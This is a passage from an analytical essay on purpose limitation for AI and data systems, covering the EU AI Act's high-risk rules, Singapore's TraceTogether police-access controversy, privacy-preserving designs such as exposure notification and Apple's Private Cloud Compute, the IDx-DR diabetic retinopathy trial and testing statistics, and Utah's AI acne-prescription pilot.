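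A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas and includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act permits high-risk systems, but their providers must manage risks, document how the system works, make it suitably accurate and enable people to oversee it.

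Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose alone determines whether the high-risk category applies to the uses in Annex III. A provider can't avoid the category by having a human make the final decision. Providers must classify a system before selling it, so the classification doesn't depend on what customers later do. Systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, are exempt if they do not profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

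"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. It does not usually make a system high-risk, but it adds to the provider's duties if the system is already high-risk. If the maker of a recruitment tool can foresee that managers will use it to choose whom to dismiss, the maker must consider that risk and warn about it.

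A recent ban covering one use of image generators relies less on what the provider says. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this. The provider cannot defend itself by pointing to a different stated purpose.

Elsewhere the Act gives providers a reason to describe their systems narrowly, whereas under the GDPR a broad purpose leaves an organisation more freedom. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect some providers to claim a specific, harmless purpose just to stay out of the high-risk category. In its draft, the European Commission tries to prevent this by considering everything a provider publishes. A line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment would not help a provider whose advertisements show the system sorting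 CVs. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many general-purpose providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

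### Rules for models without a particular purpose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Its risk categories depended on a system's purpose, and the developer of a language model could truthfully say that it had no specific purpose. During the negotiations, and with more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added duties that apply to a model however it is used. Developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

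Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that a single number cannot replace an assessment of harm to society, since much of the documented discrimination involved smaller models.

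These rules make general-purpose models easier to inspect but do not confine them to any use. A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold does not depend on purpose. If a company turned a tutoring assistant into a recruitment assistant by rewriting its instructions, the underlying model would legally be the same, although the recruitment system would still be high-risk.

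*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to determine. The European Commission's draft partly addresses this by treating linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore could not split a hiring agent into a CV reader, a scorer and an email writer and claim that none of them selects candidates.

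### What applies now

Most duties that depend on intended purpose do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
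| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

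### From hospital referrals to job applications

A hospital trains a model on referral letters from family doctors. The model reads each new letter and forwards it to the right department, such as cardiology or psychiatry, but doesn't decide which patients are urgent. From the letters, it learns which details of a person's life tend to go with which illnesses. A recruitment software company later buys the model and adapts it to read job applications. The adapted model gives lower scores to applicants whose letters resemble the referral letters of patients with long-term conditions.

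Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, the hospital would have stated before training that the model was for directing referrals. That purpose fits its reason for holding the letters, which was to treat patients. It would also have had to consider other uses, and a model that detects signs of illness in ordinary writing would obviously appeal to employers and insurers. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the hospital would have had to register the model. It could not have sold the model for screening applicants, and the company could not have used it for that. If the company had asked for anonymised letters instead, the rule for datasets would have barred it from training a screening model on them.

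Under the AI Act, the hospital's version would probably not be high-risk, since forwarding letters isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It could be high-risk if the model ranked patients by urgency, because emergency triage is on the list and other software that prioritises patients may be a medical device. The Act does not forbid the sale, but Article 25 determines who has the provider's duties afterwards. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The recruitment company would therefore be the provider of the screening tool. A second hospital that had licensed the model for its own letters, and then ran job applications through it, would also go from deployer to provider.

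The first hospital would no longer count as the provider of the version that screens applicants. Under the amended Article 25, the hospital would have to give the new provider technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing. A provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but the hospital could hardly claim this after selling the model to a recruitment company to screen applicants.

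The company would have to record where its training data came from and the purpose for which they were originally collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe that the Act does not require that purpose to be compatible with the new one. The company could truthfully write "medical care" for the data and "recruitment" for the system and still meet this requirement. It might well break other rules, because the Act requires providers to look for bias in their data, EU employment law forbids discrimination against disabled applicants, and the GDPR restricts inferences about their health. But a rejected applicant would have trouble finding out that a hospital's model had influenced the decision, let alone which words in the letter had lowered the score.

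The high-risk rules will not apply to recruitment until December 2027. If the company lawfully starts selling its tool before then, the amendment lets it keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### Objections to the proposal

Grafenstein (2018) notes that people often see purpose limitation in data protection law as a barrier to data-driven innovation. Extending it to models would restrict material that anyone may now reuse. A charity might want to use the referral model to direct callers to suitable support groups, or a neurologist might find that the voice model also detects early signs of Parkinson's disease. On a strict reading of the proposal, both would need new data and a new model.

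Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the rule would help research, because people are more willing to share their data if nobody can turn the results against them or others. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. They also argue that the law gives medical research so much freedom because the public benefits, and that this reasoning does not extend to companies that reuse the results for private gain. That is a good answer to the insurer but not to the charity. A rule that required only compatible purposes would probably allow the charity's project, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier hesitate to adopt the GDPR's compatibility factors because they consider them far too vague.

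Vague wording could also weaken the stated purpose. If the hospital registered its model for "supporting health-related decisions", the recruitment company might describe its screening as occupational health. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that they have not settled exactly how to define purposes. They see more promise in lists of permitted and forbidden uses, like those in the proposal for the European Health Data Space. A ban on using health models in recruitment would protect applicants however loosely the hospital had described its purpose, but the hospital's statement would then add little. Lists also miss uses that their writers did not anticipate, which a general duty to keep to the original purpose would catch.

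Models with published weights are the hardest to bind to a purpose, because the developer cannot recall them. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised. The proposed rule would bind everyone who downloads a model, but European authorities would struggle to enforce it against people abroad or against a company that keeps its use secret.

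Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that published models are hard to control or correct, so they want an authority to decide before publication. They also criticise the AI Act for exempting much open-source AI. The Act's final text is stricter than they feared, because the exemption does not cover systems put on the market for a high-risk use. A free recruitment tool would therefore have to meet the same requirements as a paid one. But someone who publishes a smaller model with no particular use in mind still has few duties, and nobody has to approve its release.

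Hosted access would give the creator real control, since it could refuse customers or cut them off. But it would have to notice misuse first, which could be hard if a recruitment company submitted job applications as if they were referral letters. Hosting would also leave the creator as the only party that possesses the model, which is awkward for a proposal that treats possession as a source of power. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let independent researchers examine hosted models for systemic risks, which would show outsiders some of what a model can do. The authority would also need the host's records to find out what customers use it for.

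## Singapore's contact-tracing data and the police

TraceTogether, the contact-tracing system that Singapore launched in March 2020, recorded which phones had been near each other so that health officials could find people exposed to COVID-19. It was not an AI system, but it is a useful case for judging AI systems with a declared purpose. The government gave it one narrow purpose, which it publicised widely, and later had to admit that this purpose did not bind the police.

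Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the declared one. In Singapore, a general law on criminal investigations covered the contact-tracing data from the first day, so nobody had to decide on a new use. This differs from what the term implies, which is that an operator gradually finds new uses for its data.

### The promise and the police power

The TraceTogether app exchanged codes with nearby phones over Bluetooth and kept an encrypted record of them on the user's phone for 25 days. If the user tested positive, they uploaded the record to the Ministry of Health, which could decrypt it and call the people the user had been near. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same thing without a phone. Neither the app nor the tokens collected GPS locations.

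In a reply to Parliament on 5 June 2020, the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*). By then people had downloaded the app 1.5 million times in a country of 5.7 million.

The assurance was wrong when he gave it. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. The police had tried to use the data in a murder investigation in May 2020, according to *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. They found nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app.

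The South China Morning Post reported that take-up was modest until October 2020, when the government announced that people without the app or token could be refused entry to places such as restaurants and shopping malls. By 21 December, more than 70% of residents had one or the other. In the press release *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%* (2020), the government said it was greatly encouraged by Singaporeans' "trust and participation".

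Balakrishnan already knew that the promise was false. According to the news site Mothership (2021), he later told Parliament that a member of the public had asked him in late October whether he was sure the police could not use the data in murder cases, and that his staff had found they could. Ministers then spent weeks discussing whether to exempt the data, without correcting the public statement. In early December a member of Parliament submitted a question on the subject.

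On 4 January 2021, the junior home affairs minister Desmond Tan said in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the police could obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data. The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament in his *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he "had not thought of" the Code when he made the promise.

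According to ETHOS, Singaporeans minded the broken assurance and the months of silence about it more than the loss of privacy. Some uninstalled the app or left their tokens at home. Balakrishnan said nobody would have been debating the matter if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" in June. That caveat would have made the assurance accurate, but few users would have understood from it that the police could ask for their records.

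### What the February law changed

The government introduced a bill on 1 February 2021, and Parliament passed it the next day under an urgent procedure. The *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limited public agencies to using the data for contact tracing, with an exception for police investigations and trials in seven categories of serious crime:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
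- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

These restrictions overrode every other law, so the police could no longer rely on the Code. Anyone could refuse an order that fell outside the list of crimes, and ministers could not extend that list by themselves. An official who misused the data risked two years in prison or a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the previous maximum. Once the government no longer needed the system for COVID-19, officials had to delete the data.

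The new law restricted police more than the one in force in January, which would have let an officer investigating a shoplifting demand the records. But it protected people less than the promise of June 2020 had. It also covered data already collected, so the exception applied to people who had joined because of the promise. They could leave and have their registration deleted, but if they had already uploaded their contacts after an infection scare, the government kept those records, as Balakrishnan confirmed in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

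Anyone could now read the limit, but outsiders still had little way to check whether officials followed it. The law put public officers appointed by a minister in charge of enforcement. When one member of Parliament suggested an independent channel for complaints, Balakrishnan replied that investigators in the Government Data Office, appointed by a different minister, would handle complaints. The government shut TraceTogether down in February 2023 and announced that it had deleted the personal data, apart from data connected with the 2020 murder case, but the public had no way to confirm this.

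### Trust and use before and after

A November 2020 survey found that 68% of Singaporeans had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS. The police had the power to obtain the data at the time, but people did not know this, so it did not affect their confidence. This trust was unwarranted on Jacovi and colleagues' causal account.

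People were also mistaken about a limit that did exist, which was that the app and token could not collect or track their location. Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. Up to October 2020, about three quarters of the phrases people used about the system's data security referred to collecting or tracking their location.

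Enrolment kept rising after the disclosure. It was 78% on 5 January and passed 80% by the start of February, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a government summary of the bill. By 30 April it had reached about 92% of people older than six. In the month after the disclosure, 390,000 people joined and 350 asked the government to delete their data.

These numbers do not show that trust survived. People expected to need the app or token to enter shops and workplaces, a requirement that took effect in June 2021. Many were also still waiting for a token because some collection points had run out in December. And people could stop taking part without deregistering, by leaving the token in a drawer or, as members of Parliament pointed out, by installing the app and disabling it.

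Huang and colleagues found some evidence that attitudes changed. They scored the sentiment of the words people used to describe their concerns, and the average was most negative in January 2021, even as more interviewees were using the system. But they interviewed different people each month, all at one hospital, and sentiment had already worsened after the government announced the entry rules.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, followed the same 626 people, but only from January or February to August 2021. Those who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns six months later. Privacy concerns were only weakly related to whether people intended to keep using TraceTogether voluntarily; the benefits they saw in it mattered much more. In follow-up interviews, one woman said she felt betrayed by the disclosure,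 while a man who trusted the government said that only criminals should worry.

None of this evidence shows how the disclosure alone affected trust or use. Neither study compared the same people before and after the disclosure, and the entry rules also changed behaviour over the same months.

### Keeping contact records on phones

TraceTogether's designers had put technical limits on its record, which expired after 25 days, contained no locations and stayed on the phone until someone needed it. But the health authority held the key that turned the codes back into identities, so a phone's record could be useful to anyone who could get the authority's help.

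Apple and Google released a different design, called exposure notification, in May 2020. Singapore considered it and decided in June 2020 that it did not suit local conditions. It worked as follows:

1. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to calculate a short code, which changed every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. The phone broadcast its current code over Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from other phones. The codes contained no name, number or location.
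3. A user who tested positive could choose to upload their own daily keys from the previous two weeks. The codes that their phone had received from others stayed on the phone.
4. A server published the uploaded keys. Every participating phone downloaded them, recalculated the codes they would have produced, and looked for matches in its own record.
5. If a match indicated close enough contact for long enough, the phone warned its owner. The health authority did not learn who had received a warning.

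The police could have ordered the health authority to hand over everything on that server, but they would have received only random keys from infected people and no record of whom those people had met, because contacts were not stored centrally. Investigators who seized two phones might still have been able to work out whether one had been near the other, but they would first have needed to know whose phones to seize.

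The protection also depended on how well engineers implemented the design. In 2021 the privacy company AppCensus found that Android phones were writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google changed the software.

This privacy greatly limited contact tracers, who could not see whom to call. According to ETHOS, 95% of Canadians who tested positive did not report it in their country's app, which used the Apple and Google design. In Singapore, TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

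The more private apps did not attract many users. About 16% of Canadians had downloaded theirs by March 2021. In Wyoming, only 1.1% of eligible adults had downloaded the app by November 2020, about four months after its release, according to Public Health Post's *Electronic Contact Tracing*. Use was voluntary in both places, so the comparison with Singapore reveals little about trust, but the low uptake shows that a real limit on data use does not win people over by itself.

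### Private Cloud Compute

Phones can compare lists of codes but cannot run the largest AI models. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a long set of emails, the emails may have to go to a company's servers, where the company could keep them. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle such requests from its devices without keeping the data.

Apple promises that its servers use the data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, even in error logs. It also promises that its staff cannot see the data while a server is working on it. To support these promises, Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server and restricted what the servers can record about their own operation. Each server also discards its storage encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

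The user's device checks the server before sending anything. Each server's hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running, including a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Apple lists the fingerprints of its approved software in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The device encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed fingerprint can read it. An outside company relays the request and hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder for Apple or an attacker to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

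Apple says it publishes the software within 90 days of listing it in the log. Researchers can examine it, confirm that it matches the logged fingerprint, and run it on a Mac in a test environment that Apple released in October 2024. Apple has also published the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Singaporeans could check much less. TraceTogether's code was also open, but they could not learn from it what the police might do with the records.

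Users must still trust Apple in several ways. Researchers cannot inspect the chips in its data centres, and the signed statements are only as reliable as the hardware and keys behind them. Much of the software is available only as compiled code, which is harder to study than source code. A server could use a new version for weeks before outsiders see it. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check. The design restricts what happens to a request but does not ensure a good answer, so a user could have complete privacy and still get a badly wrong summary.

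### Whether a law could repair the breach

Defenders of Singapore's law can say that it replaced a careless promise with a rule that courts could enforce. Chan (2026), in *Legal preparedness in implementing digital contact tracing apps*, sees the law as an attempt to balance collective health interests with individual privacy concerns. Balakrishnan asked Parliament who would refuse if a kidnapped child's parents found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. A law can make an exception for that case, but exposure notification could not have helped the parents, however good their reasons.

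But the law did not restore what people had been promised. Parliament could have exempted the data from the Code altogether, an alternative that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) described along with decentralised apps. It could also have acted sooner. Australia announced in April 2020, before Balakrishnan gave his assurance, that using its contact-tracing data for anything but health would be a crime. Singapore's Parliament wrote its limit in two days and could loosen it as quickly.

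An incident in Germany supports those who trust technology to limit how data is used. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating a death obtained the details of 21 people from Luca, an app for checking in to restaurants. German law already prohibited this use. Luca encrypted its records so that a venue and the health office had to cooperate to read them, but both cooperated. Prosecutors later apologised. Germany's official warning app used the Apple and Google design and had no comparable list of guests to hand over.

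The claim that only technical limits earn trust goes too far, because governments can put pressure on the companies that maintain those limits. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain, after reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. A similar order for Private Cloud Compute would probably force Apple to list altered software in the public log or change the software on people's phones. Researchers might notice either change, but only a court or a legislature could stop the order.

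Many organisations also need to keep data in readable form. A hospital must be able to open its patients' scans, so a technical design can restrict who sees them but cannot make them useless for every other purpose. European data protection law would not rule out other uses either, since it lets national legislators make exceptions for criminal investigations. A promise to limit how such data is used can be kept only if existing laws allow it, so someone has to read those laws before making the promise.

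## An AI diagnostic device approved for a single use

A medical device's declared purpose determines what its manufacturer has to prove before selling it, whereas TraceTogether's was a promise about data. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

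Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The AI device IDx-DR lets a family doctor's staff do the first check.

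### The approved use

The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, limits the device to adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff photograph each eye twice with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, and send the images to the manufacturer's servers. The software then gives one of two results, which the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) quotes as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If the photographs are too poor, the software gives neither result, and staff must retest or refer the patient.

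The device's warnings exclude several other uses. Clinics must not use it to find out whether someone has diabetes or submit scanned pictures or images from other cameras. The device does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk, or for any other disease.

Some of these limits are built into the software, which has no output for glaucoma. Others depend on the clinic's staff, who have to ask whether a patient already has a retinopathy diagnosis. American doctors may also generally use an authorised device in ways the FDA has not reviewed, although the manufacturer may not promote those uses.

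The narrow purpose has also made it easier to assign responsibility. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 people aged 22 or older who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters, lasting loss of sight, or past laser treatment or surgery on the retina. The staff who operated the device had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the retina and a scan to measure its thickness. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the device's results.

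The main analysis covered 819 people. The device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without it whom it cleared) was 90.7%. The device was wrong about 65 of the 238 people it flagged and 25 of the 581 it cleared.

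Both results exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75%.

Another 73 people completed the trial but were not in the main analysis. Forty of them had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the device had been wrong about all 40. The device gave no result for the other 33 because of poor image quality, and ten of them had the disease.

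IDx paid for the trial, and its founder was the lead author. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to it until the data were final, to guard against interference. Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, those who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a set of stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the trial's conditions: beginners took the photographs, the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, and the participants were less selectively chosen. The lower figure is more useful to a clinic. In the Netherlands, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy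 Detection*.

In the trial, the experts also noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants. The device gave six of them a negative result. The label warns patients not to rely on the device to detect any other disease, but they may never see the label.

Outsiders can read the trial and the FDA's summary, but the company keeps the source code private. The FDA turned the conditions for IDx-DR into a rule for all software of this type. The current version, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, requires manufacturers to support the indicated use with clinical data, test the device under the conditions they expect in practice, and warn against using it to screen for anything else. AEYE Health and other companies now have devices in the same class, according to the FDA's *TPLC* database.

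The software can change after the trial. IDx had to give the FDA a protocol that specifies which changes are large enough to need a new review. A 2021 update kept the same patient population and camera, and its summary, also on the Innolitics site, cites the original trial for clinical data. A clinic using the updated device therefore relies partly on a test of an older version, and on the protocol's criteria covering any change that matters.

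### Testing one use or fifty

The trial is informative because its participants resembled the people clinics would later test, and its operators and camera resembled those in ordinary practice. A developer also needs fewer tests for a device with only one use.

Suppose a system fails in an unknown proportion *p* of cases, and testers try it on *n* independent cases drawn at random from those it will be used on. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers who see 300 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Statisticians call the general result the rule of three. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

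If a system has fifty separate uses and a developer wants the same 1% bound for each, that takes 50 × 300 = 15,000 trials without a failure. Each bound then has 95% confidence, but some of the fifty could still be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the developer would need about 690 trials per use, or around 34,500 in total.

The developer might prefer to spread 300 trials across the fifty uses, six for each. If all of them succeeded, the average failure rate would probably be below 1%, but the system could still be very unreliable at one use. If it failed a third of the time at that use, it would have about a 9% chance of passing all six trials there, and the use would add less than one percentage point to the average failure rate.

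The same arithmetic limits what a narrow trial can establish about rare cases. IDx-DR detected the disease in all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. With only 16 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six.

The figure of 15,000 is right only if success at one use provides no evidence about another, which is often untrue. A model that accurately summarises letters from heart specialists will probably do well with letters from kidney specialists. If all fifty uses had the same failure rate, 300 trials would be enough for all of them. Training on many tasks may also make a system better at each one, so restricting its training could make it easier to test but worse at its job.

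But someone has to find out how far the evidence carries over, and tasks that look alike to people may not be alike for a model. The bigger problem is that an assistant that accepts any request has no fixed list of uses, and testers cannot draw a random sample from requests that nobody has thought of yet. A developer can sample past conversations to get a useful estimate of how often the assistant fails, but that estimate becomes unreliable when people start asking for different things. So the testing argument is much stronger against open-ended systems than against systems with many known uses.

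### Narrow systems that performed badly

A single purpose makes good testing possible, but developers can still skip it. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to American hospitals, offered them a model whose only purpose was to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it and there was little independent evidence that it worked.

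Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63, based on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the study's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

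Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In 2022 it overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The objection supports one of the study's conclusions, that results from one group of hospitals may not hold at another. Predicting sepsis is less of a single use than it sounds, because hospitals differ in their patients, their record-keeping and how early their doctors suspect an infection.

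Google's retinopathy system had almost the same purpose as IDx-DR and had achieved over 90% sensitivity and specificity on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade reliably, partly because many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected were referred to a specialist even when the nurse saw nothing wrong, and the trip could take a day. Slow internet connections lengthened the queues, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

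Rejecting a poor image is a sensible limit, since the alternative is to guess. But the system's accuracy on the images it accepted did not help the patients whose images it rejected. Later results from Thailand were much better. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases across nine primary care sites, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work.

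The studies tested old versions of both products, so neither is evidence about what the companies sell now. But they show that a product with a clear, narrow purpose can perform poorly. IDx-DR's advantage over the early sepsis model came less from its narrow purpose than from a trial in the setting where clinics would use it, with targets fixed in advance and a regulator that could refuse authorisation.

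### General-purpose models against clinical tools

Specialised systems do not always outperform general ones at the specialised task. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two products that doctors use to answer clinical questions, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria that doctors wrote. The general-purpose models did better, and GPT-5 scored highest. The clinical tools' answers were less complete and took less account of context.

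The comparison is not entirely fair to the clinical tools. Their makers designed them to find and cite medical literature for professionals, and a doctor who wants a source to check may prefer a shorter answer with a good reference. OpenAI also made both GPT-5 and HealthBench. Still, the clinical tools' narrower purpose did not give them an advantage on questions within that purpose.

An earlier study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), separates the effect of specialisation from other differences between products by comparing medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. When the models received three worked examples before each question, the medical versions did significantly better in 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38%. The rest were statistical ties. The extra medical training often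 helped little, perhaps because the general models had already learned from much medical text.

General-purpose models were initially much weaker on medical images. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, while GPT-5, the best model tested, got 30%. Within about two months, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same scans, and developers have released several stronger generations since.

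These results don't show that a general-purpose model could replace IDx-DR, because performance on exam questions and difficult scans is weak evidence of performance on photographs that a beginner takes in a doctor's office. They are a reason not to assume that the specialised tool must be more accurate. The better argument for the narrow device is that a trial measured its errors on the kind of patients it is meant for. A general-purpose model might make fewer errors, but a clinic would need a similar trial to know, and would have to repeat at least some of it when the developer replaced the model.

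### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying to limit an AI system to a narrow medical use while the state collects evidence about it. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients, who must be at least 18, answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

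The AI handles mild to moderate acne. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients with severe or complex cases, or who need other kinds of medication, go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages, which the company described in a blog post that ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes:

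| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, a hundred patients without a serious event would put the rate below about 3%, but doctors will have stopped any dangerous prescriptions they noticed, so this is a bound for the AI and the doctors together. In the second stage, 500 patients without a serious event would put the rate for the AI's own prescriptions below about 0.6%. That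 may be adequate for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would be a weak guarantee for a riskier drug.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure. If doctors see the AI's plan before forming their own view, they may approve prescriptions that they would not have written themselves. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so a four-week first stage may end before anyone knows whether patients' skin has improved. The company has other evidence. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

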